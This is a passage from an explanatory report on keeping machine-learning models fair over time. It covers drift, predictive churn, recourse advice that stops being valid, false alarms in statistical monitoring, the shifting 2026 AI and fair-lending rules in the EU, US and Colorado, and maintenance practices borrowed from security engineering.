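The original pneumonia model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating the model helped men more than women and widened the gap again. A team that tracked only the gap would have preferred the original model.

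Men had about 91% of the operations, so an update fitted to all patients mostly reflects men's outcomes. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 910 men and 90 women, but the true rates are now 14% for men and 10% for women. The overall rate is 13.6%. If an update raises everyone's prediction to 13.6%, the error for men falls from 4 percentage points to 0.4, while the error for women rises from zero to 3.6.

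Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without formally correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance level than usual. The updates only recalibrated scores, so complete retraining might have affected the gaps differently. But the results show that a monitoring system can keep a model accurate overall and still miss a growing problem for one group.

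Drift can also be sudden. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, alerts from a model for detecting sepsis rose by 43%, and its users temporarily switched it off. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asks whether a change in fairness should also be a reason to pause a tool, and if so, when. A team needs to answer this in advance, because the people who depend on the tool will need an alternative while it is paused.

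### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Updating a model can change decisions about people whose circumstances haven't changed. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues study this effect, called predictive churn, in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024). It can occur even when an update improves overall performance. Suppose a model decides correctly for 900 of 1,000 applicants and its replacement decides correctly for 910. That improvement could come from correcting ten mistakes and making no new ones, which changes ten decisions, or from correcting all 100 old mistakes and making 90 new ones, which changes 190.

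Some churn is pure chance, because training usually starts from random numbers. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, in batches of 50 that differed only in some of their starting numbers. The differences in accuracy within a batch were almost always small enough to be chance. Yet the share of images on which models in the same batch gave different diagnoses ranged from 1.2% in one batch for blood cells to 50% in one for breast ultrasounds. An image counts towards these figures if even one of the 50 models gives a different diagnosis, so swapping one model for another would probably change far fewer than half of the ultrasound diagnoses.

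In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 readable models to replace one that prisons in Catalonia use to judge who might reoffend. Two of these models, picked at random, disagreed about only 9% of people on average, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about as many as 60%. But in about 30% of cases, or roughly 560 of the 1,881 releases in the test, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the others. Most of these cases were close to the threshold.

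For such cases, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score from any of the models, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with their typical single model, this lowered the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the miss rate from 17% to 31%. The average of the accuracy rates for the two outcomes hardly changed, so the policy mostly exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. That trade-off may be right for prisons, but a lender could lose a lot of money if it approved everyone whom any of 78 models would approve.

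Lockfisch and colleagues suggest letting several models vote and sending cases to an expert when too few models agree. This takes extra computing and staff time. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes a less demanding way to find unstable predictions, which is to train one extra model on a resampled version of the data and see where the predictions differ. On eight chemistry datasets, this was better than a single model's uncertainty at identifying the predictions that retraining would flip. Results might differ on loan data, but a lender could easily try the method before updating its model and check the affected applications by hand.

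Decisions can change even without retraining. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran identical models on different processors and at different levels of numerical precision (how finely the computer rounds its calculations). At a strict setting, a small language model made the same 204,204 decisions on three processors. A common faster setting flipped 41 decisions on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another, and the affected people often differed between the two.

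Larger changes to the setup had larger effects. Zhang and Chu tested a bigger language model on predicting who has a job. When they ran it with 8-bit numbers, which saves computing power, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the model passed an audit it had previously failed, which had a limit of 5 points. However, in every audit whose result changed, the original result was too close to the limit to be certain. Zhang and Chu conclude that ordinary changes in numerical precision don't routinely reverse audits. A team should still record its settings and repeat its tests when it moves a model to a cheaper service.

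### Advice that expires

An update can also make a lender's advice wrong. In the credit score described earlier, which subtracts 3 points for every percentage point of debt ratio, the applicant with a ratio of 35% scored −25. If the pass mark is −10, the lender can truthfully say that lowering the ratio to 30% would be enough. Suppose the applicant takes a year to do this, and in that time defaults rise and the lender raises the pass mark to −4. The applicant now scores −10, so the lender refuses them again.

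When a model update invalidates the advice someone was given on how to change a decision, researchers call it an "unfortunate counterfactual event", according to *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023). *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that retraining on the same data can be enough to invalidate such advice.

They also show how advice can stop working once many people follow it. Suppose an employer's model scores programmers higher if they are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the employer advises rejected candidates to be more active there. Many of them install a tool that posts trivial changes every day. By the time the employer trains its next model, activity no longer indicates skill, so the model gives it no weight and the candidates gain nothing. Completing a relevant degree should remain useful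 because it makes people better programmers. König and colleagues therefore recommend advising people to change only things that cause the outcome, which requires the employer to know what those are.

Even good advice can fail when people compete for limited places. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes applicants who follow the system's recommendations but are still rejected because others have also improved and the threshold has risen.

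One response is to build in a margin, for example by telling applicants to raise their income by $1,000 when $100 would be enough today. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that no fixed margin protects against every trend, even if the model never changes. Their method forecasts how applicants' circumstances will change and bases its advice on that. It kept more advice valid in simulations, but the researchers had added the trends to the data themselves, and a lender would need a good forecast of the real ones.

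Other methods for making advice last have been hard to reproduce. *RecourseBench* (2026) retested two of them. Its results were within 15% of the originals on 36 of 72 measurements for one method and 17 of 36 for the other, though the overall patterns often held. A lender could instead put an end date on its advice and promise to honour it until then. It would have to keep the old model available and make some loans that the new model would refuse, but applicants would no longer bear the risk of an update they couldn't foresee.

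### False alarms

With so much changing, a team has to keep checking its system, but frequent checks produce false alarms that also have to be investigated. Suppose a team tests ten groups on three metrics every week, or 10 × 3 × 52 = 1,560 tests a year. At the usual 5% significance level, a test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong, so the team can expect 78 false alarms a year. If each takes half a day to investigate, that adds up to 39 working days.

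The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For all 1,560 tests, the level becomes 0.0032%. False alarms almost disappear, but so do many real ones. The table shows what happens with a lasting gap that an ordinary weekly test has an 80% chance of catching:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms expected in a year | Gap caught in a given week | Gap caught within four weeks |
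|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level | 78 | 80% | Over 99% |
| 1% level | 16 | 59% | 97% |
| Bonferroni, each week's 30 tests | 2.6 | 37% | 84% |
| Bonferroni, all 1,560 tests | 0.05 | 9% | 31% |
| 5% level, two weeks in a row | 4 | – | 90% |

With the correction for all 1,560 tests, the team would need about 3.2 times as many applicants to get back to an 80% chance of catching the gap each week.

Waiting for a second alarm looks like the best option here. It removes about 95% of the false alarms and still catches nine in ten lasting gaps within a month. But it would miss a fault that lasted only one week, and the figures depend on each week bringing new, unrelated applicants. If the team instead recalculates a 12-month average every week, one unlucky month can trigger alarms for most of a year.

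The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of having any false alarms. For each test, the team calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if nothing is wrong. It sorts the week's 30 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/30, the second with 5% × 2/30 and so on. It then raises an alarm for the largest p-value that falls below its limit and for every smaller one. This method catches more problems than Bonferroni when several occur together, but has little advantage when there is only one.

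None of these corrections identifies which gaps matter. A team running an online service that makes a million decisions a week could detect a difference of half a percentage point almost every time. The team also has to decide how large a gap must be before anyone acts, or it will spend its time on real differences too small to justify a fix.

### When the rules change

In 2026, a lender operating in Europe and the US could have planned its fairness work carefully and still had to change the plan three times.

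The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus took effect only six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley, and moved the start to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause, and other parts of the Act already apply.

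In the US, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, reversing a position that had lasted nearly 50 years. Husch Blackwell, a law firm, reports that the agency adopted the rule although most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The rule carries out several of President Trump's executive orders, including Order 14281, which turned federal agencies against disparate-impact liability. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, the organisations suing to overturn the rule say the CFPB itself acknowledges that credit discrimination will probably increase. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the law.

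State law may still require what the federal rule dropped. Leung (2026), writing for a company that sells compliance templates, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact. A national lender that stopped comparing groups in July would still have reason to compare them in those states. If the court restored the federal rule, the lender would also have a gap in its records.

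Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Act was due to apply from February 2026, and then from June 30, but on May 14 the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law focuses instead on notices, records and human review, and requires companies to explain unfavourable outcomes within 30 days.

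Even Colorado's replacement AI law may not be final. EPIC, a privacy group, says the state's attorney general has to write rules before the law takes effect and that many industries are exempt. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

For the lender's compliance team, the year might have looked like this:

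| Rules | Plan in January 2026 | Position in December 2026 | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, credit scoring | Meet high-risk duties by August 2026 | Duties start in December 2027 | Timetable, budget and supplier contracts |
| US, Regulation B | Compare groups to prepare for disparate-impact claims | Rule removed, lawsuit pending | Legal justification for the tests, instructions for each state |
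| Colorado | Manage discrimination risks from June 2026 | Notices, explanations and human review from January 2027 | Policies, letters, training and a check of the exemptions |

Much of the evidence is still useful. If the lender saves the model version, inputs and threshold behind every refusal, it can use them for a Regulation B letter, a Colorado explanation or a request under the EU's Article 86. A team that only filled in forms for the old Colorado law has much less to reuse. It makes sense to build the records and tests once, then keep a separate, short document that links them to each law.

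### Repetition a company can avoid

Companies also repeat work because nobody wrote down the reasons for a choice. Suppose an analyst equalises miss rates across groups in a tutoring model because missed pupils lose the most, and then leaves. Her successor notices a gap in false positive rates and closes it, which reopens the gap in miss rates. A year later someone else finds that gap and reports it as a new problem.

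A decision record can prevent this. It doesn't need to be long, but it should state:

- the metric, the groups and the largest acceptable gap
- the alternatives the team rejected, and why
- the data, model version and computing settings it used
- who made the decision and what would justify reopening it

Galinkin adds that teams should explain why they left out steps such as calibration, so that later staff can tell whether the omission was deliberate.

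Separate fixes for each product also waste effort. If 12 product teams each spend three weeks writing their own group comparison, the company pays for 36 weeks of work and then has 12 versions to maintain. Sharing one system would cost less and make the results comparable. An expensive tool such as LinkedIn's encrypted measurement is also easier to justify when several ranking systems can use it. But a mistake in shared code or group labels affects every product at once, so someone outside the team that built the system should test it too.

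Checks that depend on someone remembering to run them are easy to skip. Harvard Edge's textbook chapter *Responsible Engineering* recommends making them part of the release process. Companies already have software that blocks a release if it finds a memory leak, and the chapter argues that a 15% fall in accuracy for elderly users should block a release too. It estimates that training a model with fairness constraints takes 5–15% longer, and that live bias monitoring adds 10–20 milliseconds to each prediction.

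A release test needs the same care with false alarms as weekly monitoring. If it makes 30 independent comparisons at the 5% level and blocks the release when any of them fails, it will block a perfectly fair model 79% of the time. Engineers would soon disable it. A better test checks one or two metrics that the team chose in advance and allows for a stated margin. A named person can override it, but only with a written reason.

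Teams should review a system between releases when it gets a new data source, a different threshold, a supplier's update or different hardware, when the law changes, or when complaints cluster. The results of Davis and colleagues suggest adding group-level triggers, since their system monitored only overall calibration and some gaps between groups grew.

The evidence for these remedies is mostly indirect. The failures they address are well documented, and the same findings recur in Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies. But Galinkin and the textbook argue for their methods without comparing teams that use them with teams that don't. The textbook also says that systems failing its requirements "do not deploy, period". This is more a recommendation than a description of current practice, because hardly any of the practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed had a fairness metric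 that a system could fail.

### Is this ordinary maintenance?

Galinkin, who worked for the security company Rapid7, thinks the complaint about endless work rests on the wrong expectation. Security engineers don't expect to finish a program and never find another weakness in it. Proving that software is free of exploitable faults can take more work than writing it, so they try to prevent what they can, detect the rest and respond quickly. Galinkin adapts their routine to AI in five steps:

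1. Planning: review earlier problems and decide what people will do if the system has to go offline.
2. Design review: trace where the data come from, what happens automatically after a prediction, and how the team will notice drift.
3. Harm modelling: list ways the system could hurt people, including ways users could hurt each other.
4. Penetration testing: have skilled people try to make the complete system cause harm, not just the model.
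5. Incident response: keep the service going if possible, find the cause, repair the harm and return to planning.

For a lender, the last step might start with a report that a new model refuses too many older applicants. The team would first check what had changed and run the same applications through the previous version. If that version approved them, the team could restore it while looking for the faulty component. This is much faster than starting a new fairness investigation, but it works only if the lender kept the old version.

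The comparison with security is convincing for drift, updates and records, but weaker when people disagree about what counts as a fault. Almost everyone agrees that a stranger shouldn't be able to read a bank's customer files, and fixing that fault rarely exposes another customer's data. A fairness fix, however, can easily make another group worse off, as Amsterdam's reweighting did. Going back to the old process may not be safe either, since Amsterdam's caseworkers had their own biases.

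Unfairness can also be harder to detect than a break-in, because a single refusal letter looks the same whether or not the model treats a group unfairly. The pattern may appear only across thousands of decisions.

Galinkin acknowledges that the routine assumes companies can identify and resolve harms, want to do so and have people with the right skills. Galinkin concedes that most companies lack those skills, and only three of 28 organisations in a 2021 survey tested the security of their machine-learning systems. Galinkin expects each cycle to be shorter and easier than the last, but gives no data to support this. The cycle can also end at a planning review if the company decides not to use AI for the task.
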